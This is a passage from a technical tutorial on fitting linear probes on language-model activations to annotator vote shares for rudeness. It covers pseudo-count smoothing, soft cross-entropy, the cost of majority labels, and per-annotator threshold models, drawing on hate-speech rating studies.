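The formula covers only random sampling error. Fifty students give a precise estimate of what students think, but adding more students won't make it an estimate for the general public. If the same five people judge every comment and they are strict, all the shares will be too low, and the errors won't cancel out across comments.

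### Smoothing small counts

Small groups of annotators are often unanimous when the population isn't. For example, 12% of people don't find comment E rude, but five random annotators would all call it rude 53% of the time. The raw vote share is then 1, which corresponds to an infinite score, so training on it pushes the probe's output towards 1, as a hard label does.

Adding a few imaginary votes, called pseudo-counts, prevents this. If k of N annotators say yes, the smoothed share is

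(k + α)/(N + 2α)

For five yes votes out of five, α = 0.5 gives a smoothed share of 0.92 and α = 1 gives 0.86. For 100 out of 100, the smoothed shares are 0.995 and 0.990. Smoothing therefore distinguishes a unanimous panel of five from one of 100, while the raw share is 1 for both. With K possible labels instead of two, smoothing adds α to each label's count and Kα to the total.

The drawback of adding imaginary votes is that every share moves towards 0.5. Averaged over many panels of five, the estimate for E would be 0.82 with α = 0.5 and 0.77 with α = 1, both below the true 0.88. For rare concepts, it is better to divide the imaginary votes according to the concept's overall frequency. If 5% of all votes are yes, adding 0.05 yes votes and 0.95 no votes to a panel with no yes votes out of five gives an estimate of 0.008, compared with 0.083 for α = 0.5.

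### Asking annotators for probabilities

A single vote also doesn't show how sure the annotator was. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked annotators for probabilities instead. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frog and truck, and collected 6,200 responses from 248 crowdworkers on 1,000 images, about six per image. Earlier annotators had disagreed on most of these images.

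Each participant named the most probable class and its probability, optionally did the same for a second class, and marked any classes the image definitely didn't show. The remaining classes shared the leftover probability equally. For example, if someone gave truck 70% and automobile 20% and ruled out six of the other eight classes, the last two would get 5% each. The soft label was the average of the participants' distributions.

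Collins and colleagues compared their labels with CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 ordinary votes per image. The entropies of the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.60, and classifiers trained on either set performed about equally well. A typical response took 32 seconds and an ordinary vote took 1.8 seconds, so six responses took 192 seconds per image, while 51 votes took 92. Asking six people for only the top class and its probability would take an estimated 77 seconds per image, with similar performance. The full method is mainly useful when suitable annotators are scarce, as in medicine.

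An average probability also differs from a vote share. If all 100 annotators thought comment D was 73% likely to be rude, all 100 would vote "rude", so the average probability would be 0.73 but the vote share would be 1. Collins and colleagues also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, so each answer may combine the participant's own doubts with a forecast of others' votes.

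Asking annotators for probabilities reduces the number of annotators needed most when individuals are unsure, as with a blurry photograph. It helps less when each person is confident but people disagree, because six people who are all certain provide no more information about the population than six ordinary votes. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels, but 83% of responses contained only one.

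### Keeping the votes usable

Researchers should store each vote separately, with an anonymous annotator identifier and the date, and use a separate code for missing answers. They should report raw counts alongside vote shares, because a share of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.18 if it comes from 4 votes out of 5 and 0.04 if it comes from 80 out of 100.

The votes should come with a description of the annotator pool. Xu and Jurgens report that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does, so recording only age and nationality may miss important differences between annotators. They also caution against predicting an individual's labels from group membership, since demographic effects vary from task to task.

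Some annotators' votes should be reserved for evaluation. With 100 annotators, 60 could supply the vote shares for training and the other 40 the vote shares for evaluation. If the same people supply both, a probe can score well by reproducing the quirks of that panel.

Comments that annotators disagree on should stay in the data because, as with comment C, they may be the only ones that separate a model's own concept from its prediction of human verdicts. Ohman and Koufakou note that researchers often discard such comments.

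Votes by language models belong in a separate column because they come from a different population. A hundred answers sampled from one model show how much that model varies, which may not match how much 100 people differ. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) provides a little evidence that the patterns differ. In the study, one expert reader and three families of language models divided Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. When the reader repeated the task months later, they divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, using a similar sequence of roles shifted by one step. Repeated model runs began the sequence at the same places. The study had only one human reader, so it can't show how general this contrast is.

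### Datasets with many votes

Four public datasets are useful for work on label distributions.

| Dataset | What people judged | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 4,645 language-inference items, about two-thirds of them chosen for low agreement | 100 per item |
| CIFAR-10H | The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 | About 51 per image |
| DICES | The safety of conversations with chatbots | More than 100 per conversation in the smaller of its two parts, from a demographically varied pool |
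| POPQUORN | Offensiveness, politeness and two other language tasks | Fewer than 10 per text on average, from about 1,500 people chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race |

ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H have enough votes per item to estimate vote shares precisely, but their questions are about inference and object recognition. DICES and POPQUORN cover topics closer to rudeness and record who the annotators were. POPQUORN's vote shares for individual items are too noisy to use as precise targets, so it is better suited to comparing groups of annotators.

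## Fitting a linear probe to vote shares

Training a probe on vote shares differs from ordinary logistic regression only in the target, which for comment i is its vote share p_i instead of a 0 or a 1. The probe still computes a score z = w·h + b and outputs q = sigmoid(z).

### The loss and its gradient

Averaged over n comments, soft cross-entropy is

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [p_i ln q_i + (1 − p_i) ln(1 − q_i)]

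*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) uses the same loss to train a linear classifier on another classifier's probabilities. Here the annotators supply the probabilities.

Because ln q = z − ln(1 + e^z) and ln(1 − q) = −ln(1 + e^z), the loss for one comment simplifies to

ln(1 + e^z) − pz

The derivative of this expression with respect to the score z is q − p. The score depends on w through w·h, so the gradients are

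- for w: (1/n) Σ (q_i − p_i) h_i
- for b: (1/n) Σ (q_i − p_i)

Each training step moves w against the gradient. The step adds some of a comment's activation to w if the output for that comment is below its vote share, and subtracts some if the output is above it, in proportion to the gap. A comment whose output equals its vote share has no effect. With a hard label the gap never closes, because a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1.

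The second derivative of the loss with respect to z is q(1 − q), which is always positive, so the loss is convex in w and b. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum. The vote share doesn't appear in the second derivative, so the loss is no harder to optimise with fractional labels than with hard ones.

Other losses lack some of these properties. *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022) compares cross-entropy with KL divergence, reverse KL divergence and squared error. KL divergence has the same gradient as cross-entropy. Reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions and is infinite for any comment with unanimous votes, unless the analyst smooths the shares. The derivative of squared error, (q − p)², has an extra factor of q(1 − q), which is about 0.01 at q = 0.99. A comment therefore changes the probe's weights very little when the probe's prediction is confident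 but wrong.

### One row per vote

Suppose k_i of the N_i annotators who judged comment i said yes. If every vote is a separate training example with a hard label, the total loss is

−Σ [k_i ln q_i + (N_i − k_i) ln(1 − q_i)] = Σ N_i H(p_i, q_i)

Ordinary logistic regression on the individual votes is therefore the same as soft cross-entropy with each comment weighted by its number of votes. If every comment has 100 votes, the weights are equal, and unweighted soft cross-entropy gives the same probe.

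Software that accepts only hard labels can fit vote shares if each comment is entered as two rows with the same activation, one labelled 1 with a sample weight of k_i and one labelled 0 with a weight of N_i − k_i. For comment D, the weights are 73 and 27.

These weights give a comment with 100 votes 20 times the influence of one with five. That is sensible when the extra votes only make a share more precise. But if researchers collected extra votes on the most contested comments, those comments would dominate the fit. Weights of p_i and 1 − p_i count every comment equally.

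Some software sums the loss over duplicated rows instead of averaging it, so 100 votes per comment make a penalty on w 100 times weaker relative to the data. The two rows for a comment also need to go in the same split, or the test set will contain activations from the training set.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one vote per comment at random on each pass through the data gives, on average, the same gradient as training on the vote shares.

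### The five comments on a line

Suppose each activation is a single number and comments A to E have activations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With w = 0 and b = 0, the probe outputs 0.5 for every comment. The sum of (q − p)h is then −1.98, so the first step increases w. Training on the vote shares ends at w = 0.996 and b = 0. The weight would be exactly 1 if the shares weren't rounded to two decimals.

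With majority labels, a larger w always lowers the loss, because any positive w already separates the comments correctly.

| Weight w | Output on D | Loss with majority labels (without C) | Loss with vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.220 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.073 | 0.605 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.003 | 1.161 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 2.179 |

Adding a penalty αw² to the average loss gives these results:

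| Penalty α | w from majority labels | Output on D | w from vote shares | Output on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.42 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 4.12 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

With α = 0.1, the majority-label probe's prediction is closer to the true share of 0.73 than the vote-share probe's. This is a coincidence, and the majority labels provide no basis for choosing that α. As the penalty weakens, the vote-share probe's prediction converges to 0.73, while the majority-label probe's moves away from it.

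### More dimensions than comments

Real activations are much longer, and a probe for Llama-3-8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, counting the offset. To fit every vote share exactly, the probe must satisfy one linear equation per comment:

w·h_i + b = ln(p_i/(1 − p_i))

With up to 4,097 comments, these equations almost always have a solution, provided that no share is exactly 0 or 1. Randomly shuffling the vote shares among the comments would not change this. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that the activations contain information about rudeness.

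An exact fit also reproduces the sampling error in the votes. On a panel of five, one changed vote can turn a 3–2 split into 4–1, which moves the target score from 0.41 to 1.39, about the distance between neighbouring comments in the running example. On a panel of 100, one more vote for "rude" moves the target score of D by only 0.05.

Phuong and Lampert analyse the case without sampling error, in which the training labels are exact probabilities from a linear classifier with weights w*. If there are at least as many examples as dimensions, gradient descent starting from zero recovers w* exactly. With fewer examples, it finds the projection of w* onto the span of the training activations, so the probe matches w* in the directions the examples cover and has zero weight in directions orthogonal to them.

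*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite extreme, where each example has one label drawn at random from the true probabilities, like asking one random annotator about each comment. With these noisy labels, minimising the loss no longer gives w*, even when there are more examples than dimensions.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a limit for when w* uses only a few coordinates of the activation. Any method that treats all directions alike, including gradient descent on the logistic loss, then has an excess loss of at least the order of (d − 1)/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. Methods that favour weights on few coordinates can reduce this to the order of s log d/n, where s is the number of relevant coordinates. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, also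 favours such solutions, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tests one alongside the usual penalty on squared weights. An L1 penalty might not help with rudeness, because the concept may occupy more than a few coordinates.

An analyst must use comments that the probe hasn't seen to choose the strength of the penalty. The grammaticality probes use a separate development set for this. For a vote-share probe, the development score should be the cross-entropy with the votes, because accuracy against majority labels doesn't depend on how far an output is from 0.5.

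The choice of layer needs the same care. Trying seven penalties on each of 32 layers produces 224 probes, and the best of them will score better on the development set than it would on new comments. A third set of comments, used only once, gives a fair estimate of its performance. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) trained probes for 28 emotion labels on seven language models and split its 36,308 examples 70/15/15 for training, validation and testing, but its procedure for choosing the layer wasn't fully separate from the test data. The paper therefore treats its results as evidence that a linear probe can recover the labels, not as an unbiased estimate of how well the best layer generalises.

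### Direction and scale

We can write a probe's weights as w = s·u, where u has length 1. The direction u determines how the probe ranks comments, and the scale s determines how quickly the output rises from 0 to 1 along that direction. A monitor that flags the highest-scoring comments needs only the direction and a cut-off, but predicting vote shares also requires the scale.

When hard labels are separable and training has no penalty, w converges in direction but not in length. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that its direction very slowly approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the closest examples on either side. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes w late in training as growing longer while slowly rotating. The direction therefore depends on when training stops.

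The maximum-margin direction can differ from the direction that determines the votes. Suppose each activation has a second coordinate that doesn't affect any annotator's vote.

| Comment | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |

A probe trained on the vote shares has weights of about (1, 0) and ignores the second coordinate. The maximum-margin boundary for the majority labels has weights proportional to (2, 1), 27 degrees from the vote-share probe's direction. With weights of (2, 1), D and E both score 4, although 15 more annotators found E rude.

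The error can also change how a comment is classified. A new comment at (−0.5, 2) would have a vote share of 0.38, so most people wouldn't find it rude. But with weights of (2, 1) its score is 1, so the probe classifies it as rude.

### When majority labels give the right direction

Under some conditions, majority labels do lead to the same direction as vote shares. The classic result comes from Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*. They consider an outcome that depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, while the analyst fits a model with the wrong curve between that sum and the outcome. A sigmoid fitted to majority labels is an example, because the chance of a majority rises much more steeply than the vote share. The fit still recovers the weights up to a constant factor if three conditions hold:

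- The loss is convex in the score.
- The expected loss has a proper minimum.
- For any other weighted sum of the inputs, its average value is a linear function of the relevant sum.

The last condition holds if the inputs have an elliptical distribution, such as a normal distribution, whose contours of equal density are ellipses.

This works because of the form of the gradient, which is the average of (q − y)h, where y is the majority label. The gradient is zero at the minimum. Suppose w points along u, the direction that determines the votes, and the activations have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. Both q and the probability of y then depend only on the position along u. At any position, the rest of the activation averages to zero and contributes nothing to the gradient, so only the scale of w remains to be determined. If the variances differ between directions, the same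 argument applies after rescaling the activations. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) gives a short proof of the central step for elliptical inputs.

The two-coordinate example violates two of the conditions. Its majority labels are separable, so the loss has no minimum. The second coordinate also isn't a linear function of the first, since it takes the values 0, −2, 0, 2 and 0 as the first increases. Real activations can violate the linearity condition too, for example if they form clusters by topic or language.

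Annotators with different values violate the assumption that one weighted sum determines the votes. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators object only to swearing and 40 only to condescension. A condescending comment without swearing gets 40 "rude" votes, so its majority label is "not rude". The majority label depends entirely on swearing, so with more data a majority-label probe would learn to ignore condescension. A vote-share probe must give condescension some weight, because a condescending comment gets 40 more "rude" votes than a harmless one. Neither probe describes both groups correctly, which is a reason to fit annotators separately.

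### How much majority voting costs

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares the two kinds of label mathematically. In its model, N annotators vote independently on each item, and each annotator's probability of voting yes depends on the item's position along a direction they all share. The researcher fits a logistic regression to either all the votes or the majority labels.

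If the true curve is a sigmoid and the activations are normally distributed, both methods converge to the right direction as the number of items grows, but only the fit to all the votes also converges to the right scale. Training on majority labels makes the probe overconfident because its weights are too large by a factor that grows in proportion to √N, where N is the number of annotators. Four times as many annotators will therefore about double this factor.

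The majority-label probe is overconfident about people's votes because it estimates the probability that a panel's majority says yes. If 55% of people find a comment rude, a majority of 100 annotators will call it "rude" about 84% of the time. An output of 0.84 would therefore be correct for the majority label but would overstate the vote share by 29 percentage points.

Majority voting also makes the estimated direction less precise. With N annotators and a fixed number of items, the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/N when the probe is trained on all the votes, but only 1/√N when it is trained on majority labels. This is because a majority label is informative only when the outcome of the vote is in doubt. With many annotators, that is true only of items very close to an even split, which make up a fraction of about 1/√N of the data.

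The loss from majority voting is small when annotators split almost evenly on a very large share of the items. It is larger when most items are easy, and the labels may then become separable. In the easiest cases, adding annotators makes the majority-label probe less stable.

Cheng and colleagues prove that different scales can produce exactly the same distribution of majority labels if the number of annotators and the shape of the curve also differ. Someone who has only the majority labels, and doesn't know how the researchers produced them, therefore can't recover the scale, even with a larger dataset.

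Majority labels can give a more precise direction than all the votes when there are enough annotators and the probe fits the wrong curve. For example, if a tenth of annotators answer at random, vote shares stay between 0.05 and 0.95, and no sigmoid fits them exactly. Cheng and colleagues show that with a wrong curve, the variance of the direction from all the votes stops falling as N grows, while the variance from majority labels keeps falling in proportion to 1/√N. They propose estimating the curve from the data and then refitting the weights with all the votes, which restores the faster rate.

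These results assume that every annotator's curve passes through 0.5 at the same point. Annotators can differ in how consistent they are, but they must all have the same threshold, so none can be stricter than another. This is a strong assumption for rudeness, and adding a separate offset for each annotator relaxes it.

Cheng and colleagues tested the theory with what are in effect linear probes on a frozen image network. One dataset had 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 votes per photograph. They reduced the 2,048 numbers in each activation to 25, to avoid having more dimensions than items. Using all the votes gave better predictions and calibration than using majority labels. The error measure counted mismatches with individual annotators, so the result is about predicting votes rather than the correct species.

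The same pattern held on 441 images from CIFAR-10H on which annotators agreed at most 90% of the time. The methods differed little on the full dataset, where more than 80% of images had unanimous votes, so the choice of label matters mainly for items that people disagree about.

### More than two answers

If annotators choose among K answers, the probe needs a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each answer. The softmax function turns the K scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

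q_k = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

The loss for one comment is −Σ_k p_k ln q_k, where p_k is the fraction of annotators who chose answer k. Its derivative with respect to the score of answer k is q_k − p_k, as in the two-answer case. Adding the same vector to every w_k doesn't change the outputs, so only differences between the weight vectors are meaningful. With two answers, the difference between the two vectors is the weight vector w of the ordinary probe.

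Some researchers also use a softmax to turn vote counts into targets, which is a separate step. *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) compares this with dividing the counts by their total. Softmax targets gave higher accuracy on a dataset with about five votes per item (80.0% against 79.0%) and on one with about 2.5 (84.9% against 83.5%). On CIFAR-10H, which has 51 votes per image, dividing by the total gave higher accuracy (66.6% against 65.5%).

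Accuracy here means agreement with a single correct label. Softmax targets are unsuitable for a probe that should reproduce vote shares because they exaggerate the majority. They turn a 3–2 split into 0.73 instead of 0.6, and a 4–1 split into 0.95 instead of 0.8. The 73–27 split on comment D becomes almost exactly 1, which is effectively a hard label. Pseudo-counts fill in the missing answers without exaggerating the majority.

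### What a single vote share leaves out

A distribution over "yes" and "no" is fully described by one number, the share of "yes" votes. A share of 0.50 may mean that half the annotators find a comment very rude and the other half find nothing wrong with it, or that they all find it slightly rude but disagree on whether slight rudeness counts. A linear probe trained on vote shares has the same target in both cases, so its output can't be used to distinguish a contested comment from one that everyone finds slightly rude.

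Asking for more detail separates the two cases. Suppose 100 annotators can answer "not rude", "slightly rude" or "very rude".

| Kind of comment | Not rude | Slightly rude | Very rude | Entropy | Mean rating (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Moderately rude | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe fitted to vote shares for three answers has two independent directions. One can represent how rude a comment is, and the other can represent whether the votes are mostly for the middle answer or for the two extremes.

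Another solution is to train a second probe to predict disagreement, using a target that the vote share doesn't already determine. Suitable targets include the spread of ratings and the share of annotators who change their answer when asked again. The entropy of yes-or-no votes is unsuitable because it can be calculated from the vote share.

*Scaling and Disagreements* also adds a second linear read-out, which computes a positive number for each item. The classifier's scores are multiplied by this number, making the predicted distribution flatter or more peaked. The classifier learns the scores and the multiplier together from the votes. The multiplier helped when annotators were choosing almost arbitrarily between overlapping labels, but not when they disagreed because of their own views, as they do about offensive language. Yes-or-no votes on a comment constrain only the product of the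 multiplier and the score, so the multiplier isn't a reliable measure of how contested the comment is.

### Fitting graded measures by least squares

Some concepts are labelled with measurements instead of votes. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, studied a network that detects tumours in images of breast tissue. Pathologists consider the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, which all vary by degree. Graziani and colleagues measured these properties in 300 image patches and used least squares to find the direction in activation space along which each measurement increases fastest. This avoided the arbitrary cut-off needed to sort images into "large nuclei" and "not large nuclei".

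Each fit was judged by R², the share of the variation in a measurement that the regression explains. Most of the concepts were already recoverable in early layers. R² for the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, was unstable and averaged almost zero, so the vectors for that concept may have been random directions. With more dimensions than patches, R² on the training data would be 1 for any concept, so only R² on new data would be informative.

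To test whether the network's output responds to each direction, Graziani and colleagues also calculated how the tumour score changes when an activation moves a small distance along each vector. Moving toward more contrast in the nuclei raised the score, while moving toward higher correlation, a texture measure, lowered it.

Least squares also works on vote shares. For the five comments on a line, it predicts 0.5 + 0.198h, which is within about 0.03 of every share. But at h = 3 it predicts 1.09, which is impossible for a vote share, while the logistic probe predicts 0.95. Under Li and Duan's conditions, both methods recover the same direction, so least squares is a reasonable choice if only the direction matters. It is the natural choice for average ratings on a scale, although an average rating doesn't distinguish contested comments from moderate ones.

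There is some evidence that graded labels improve the direction in language models too. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) looked for vectors that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They produced examples of each concept by putting an instruction in front of a prompt, such as to play someone afraid of marriage. The usual method labels all such prompts 1 and all others 0. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the 1 with how much the model attended to the instruction.

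For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of 512 concepts that they could steer successfully from 78% to more than 90%. Those figures are for a non-linear method, but graded labels also helped with linear regression. The grades came from the model's own computations, so the result supports graded targets in general but doesn't show whether human vote shares would bring the same improvement.

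## Fitting a separate probe for each annotator

The even split on comment C could mean that all 100 annotators were undecided, or that 50 were certain of one answer and 50 of the other. A probe trained on vote shares can't distinguish these cases. Knowing who cast each vote makes it possible to distinguish them, if the same people also judged other comments.

Suppose C contains swearing, and the same 100 people also judge a comment F, which is condescending but has no swearing. If half of them find F rude, C and F have the same vote share, but the combinations of answers people give to the two comments depend on why they disagree.

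| Reason for the even splits | Both rude | Only C rude | Only F rude | Neither rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is undecided | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Half have a low threshold and half a high one | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Half object to swearing and half to condescension | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The counts for undecided annotators are averages, and a real panel would differ from them by a few votes.

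### Four models on the same activations

Several models fall between one probe shared by all annotators and a separate probe for each. All take the same frozen activation h as input, but they differ in how much they let annotators vary. The last column gives the number of trained parameters for 100 annotators and Llama-3-8B's 4,096-dimensional activations.

| Model | Score for annotator a | Values to fit |
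|---|---|---|
| Pooled probe | w·h + b | 4,097 |
| Threshold probe | w·h − t_a | 4,196 |
| Deviation probe, with two extra directions | (w + Uc_a)·h − t_a | 12,588 |
| Separate probes | w_a·h − t_a | 409,700 |

A sigmoid turns each score into the probability that annotator a says yes. The training data have one row per vote, and the loss is the same cross-entropy as for the pooled probe.

To fit the threshold probe, an analyst adds 100 columns to the activations, one per annotator. Each row has a 1 in that voter's column and a 0 in the others. Ordinary logistic regression on the wider table gives w, and the weights on the new columns are the thresholds with their signs reversed. Someone who called every comment rude would get a threshold of minus infinity, so the fit needs a penalty that pulls each threshold towards the group's average. Xu and Jurgens use the term "partial pooling" for compromises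 like this between a single shared model and a separate model for each annotator. They cite evidence that partial pooling gives the best balance between flexibility and generalisation.

The deviation probe gives each annotator the direction w + v_a, where v_a is that person's departure from the shared direction w. The simplest version adds a penalty on the squared length of v_a to the loss. A very strong penalty forces every v_a to zero, which reduces the model to the threshold probe. With no penalty, the model is equivalent to fitting a separate probe for each annotator.

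The version in the table saves parameters by building every deviation from two shared directions, the columns of U, so the vector c_a contains only two numbers per person. For comments C and F, one shared direction pointing from condescension towards swearing would be enough. People who object to swearing would have a positive weight on it, and people who object to condescension a negative one. The loss isn't convex in U and c_a together, but it is convex in each when the other is fixed, so the analyst can alternate between them, solving a logistic regression each time.

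Separate probes are the easiest to fit, since each annotator's set of votes goes into its own regression, but they need by far the most votes per person. Someone who judged 20 comments provides only 20 votes for fitting 4,097 values. If the direction is already known, only the annotator's threshold has to be estimated, and n votes on borderline comments give it a standard error of about 2/√n, which is 0.45 for 20 votes and 0.20 for 100. Votes on clear-cut comments are less informative.

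### Choosing by held-out likelihood

An analyst can compare the models by how well they predict individual votes on new comments. The analyst holds out some comments with all their votes, fits each model to the rest, and averages −ln(p) over the held-out votes, where p is the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual answer. Every annotator needs votes in both the fitting set and the held-out set.

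In the example with C and F, suppose that members of a firm camp vote with it 95% of the time and that there are enough similar comments to make estimation error negligible. The average losses would be as follows.

| Reason for the even splits | Pooled probe | Threshold probe | Separate probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is undecided | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Different thresholds | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
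| Different objections | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.199 |

Thresholds don't help when annotators object to different things, because they all say "rude" equally often. When annotators are undecided, the richer models would do slightly worse in practice than the table shows, because they would fit chance patterns in the training votes.

Votes on the same comment aren't independent, and neither are votes by the same person, so the analyst should resample whole comments and whole annotators to judge whether a difference in loss is reliable. If each person cast only a few dozen votes, separate probes would have a higher loss than the threshold probe even if people's directions differed, so that result would be only weak evidence that people share a direction.

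### Why the pooled curve is flatter

Suppose three annotators share a direction but have thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.

| Score w·h | Threshold −1 | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Each annotator's curve rises by 0.25 per unit of score at its steepest point. The average rises by only 0.21 at its steepest, because the three curves are steepest at different scores. A pooled probe fitted to the average will therefore have smaller weights than any individual annotator's probe. If the thresholds were −3, 0 and 3, the average at a score of 2 would be 0.71. Small weights in a pooled probe can therefore come from annotators who are each decisive but have different thresholds.

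This matters when the threshold probe predicts a vote share. The correct prediction for a comment with a score of 2 is the average of the three probabilities, 0.85. Putting the average threshold, 0, into the formula gives 0.88, which is too high.

Thresholds also correct for which annotators happened to judge a comment. About 73% of annotators with a threshold of 1 would call this comment rude, compared with 95% of those with a threshold of −1. The threshold probe can attribute that gap to the annotators, whereas a pooled probe treats it as a difference between comments. This is useful when each comment has three or four votes.

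### One graded concept or several

If the threshold probe predicts new votes as well as the richer models do, and the annotators cast enough votes for a fair test, the simplest explanation is that they share one graded concept and apply different thresholds to it. If giving each annotator a separate direction clearly improves the predictions, annotators are probably applying the same word to different concepts. Neither result shows whether the probed model uses any annotator's direction.

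Annotators' probes can differ even when the annotators share the same concept. One annotator may answer more erratically than another, which flattens their probability curve without changing the probe's direction. An additional model with the score s_a(w·h) − t_a allows for this, where s_a measures how consistently the annotator follows the shared direction. Annotators may also have judged different kinds of comments. If one person saw only political arguments and another only film reviews, their probes can differ because each probe learned what accompanies rudeness in that material.

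The angle between two annotators' probes is a poor measure of whether their concepts differ. Because the probes have thousands of dimensions, even two fitted to separate halves of the same person's votes can point in quite different directions. A better test is to take the first annotator's direction, refit only its scale and threshold to the second annotator's votes, and see how well it predicts the second annotator's votes on new comments. If it predicts them as well as a direction learned from someone known to agree with the second annotator, the evidence for a separate concept is weak.

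### Measuring thresholds for hate speech

Psychometricians developed threshold models long before anyone applied them to language models, mainly to adjust exam marks for harsh and lenient examiners. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used one on 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 US crowdworkers. Each comment received ratings on ten questions, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it supported genocide. The model is

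log[p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that annotator j gives comment n the rating k rather than k − 1 on question i. Here θ_n is the hatefulness of the comment, δ_i is how extreme a comment must be to score highly on the question, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching rating k. The annotator's "severity", α_j, works like t_a in the threshold probe. A high value means a comment must be more hateful before the annotator gives it a high rating, which is the opposite of what "severity" suggests.

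With a single yes-or-no question, the right side reduces to θ_n − α_j plus a constant. The threshold probe replaces θ_n with w·h, so it can score comments that nobody has rated. In the psychometric model, every comment has its own θ_n, and annotators who share no comments, even indirectly, can't be compared. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each annotator 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a common reference set, spread over the whole range of hatefulness, and assigned them so that chains of shared comments linked all the annotators.

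The estimated reliability of the severity values was 94%, although each person rated only 26 comments. Each comment had ten questions, so each person's severity was estimated from up to 260 ratings. The true precision is probably lower, because the model treats a person's ten answers about a comment as independent given the model's four terms, and someone who misreads a comment is likely to misjudge it on several questions.

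Kennedy and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, to predict the ratings from the text and the annotator's severity. The hatefulness scores computed from its predictions had a correlation of 0.843 with the measured scores. A simpler version that predicted the score directly reached 0.839. Fine-tuning changed the network itself, so these figures don't show how well a linear probe on frozen activations would do.

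The released dataset includes only the 8,472 annotators who passed quality filters, according to *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). The filters removed annotators with extreme severity and those whose ratings were much more or less random than the model expected. They can also remove sincere dissenters, because the ratings of an annotator who consistently applies a different concept will appear random under a model that allows only one concept. Removing annotators with extreme thresholds makes the population seem more uniform than it was.

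### When one threshold per person is not enough

The same data can be used to test whether a person's threshold depends on whom a comment attacks. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, fitted the model once to comments about Black people and once to comments about white people, holding the question difficulties fixed. For each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds, they subtracted the severity estimated in one fit from the severity estimated in the other.

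For comments of equal measured hatefulness, the median Black annotator's odds of giving a higher rating were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when it was white. For the median white annotator, they were 0.97 times as high. But annotators varied widely within each group, and both groups included some who tended to give higher ratings when the target was Black and others who did so when the target was white.

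They also fitted a single model with a separate adjustment for each combination of annotator and target group. This is a deviation probe in which the analyst chooses the extra direction, the comment's target, in advance. Most of the individual adjustments weren't significantly different from zero. But 26 comments per person, only some of which concern race, are too few to detect a moderate difference, so this result doesn't show that most people apply one threshold to all targets.

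### Separate classifiers and shared layers

Research on language classifiers instead gave each annotator their own output layer. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested this on 27,665 posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. They fine-tuned BERT-base, an early language model, in several ways, including training a complete network for each annotator and training a single network with a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator.

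A majority vote among the separate networks predicted the human majority label less well (F1 of 53.5) than a classifier trained on majority labels (57.3), probably because some annotators had labelled few posts. Separate heads on a shared network did better than both (59.5). They also predicted individual labels better than the separate networks (63.2 against 60.9) and took 22 minutes to train instead of 158.

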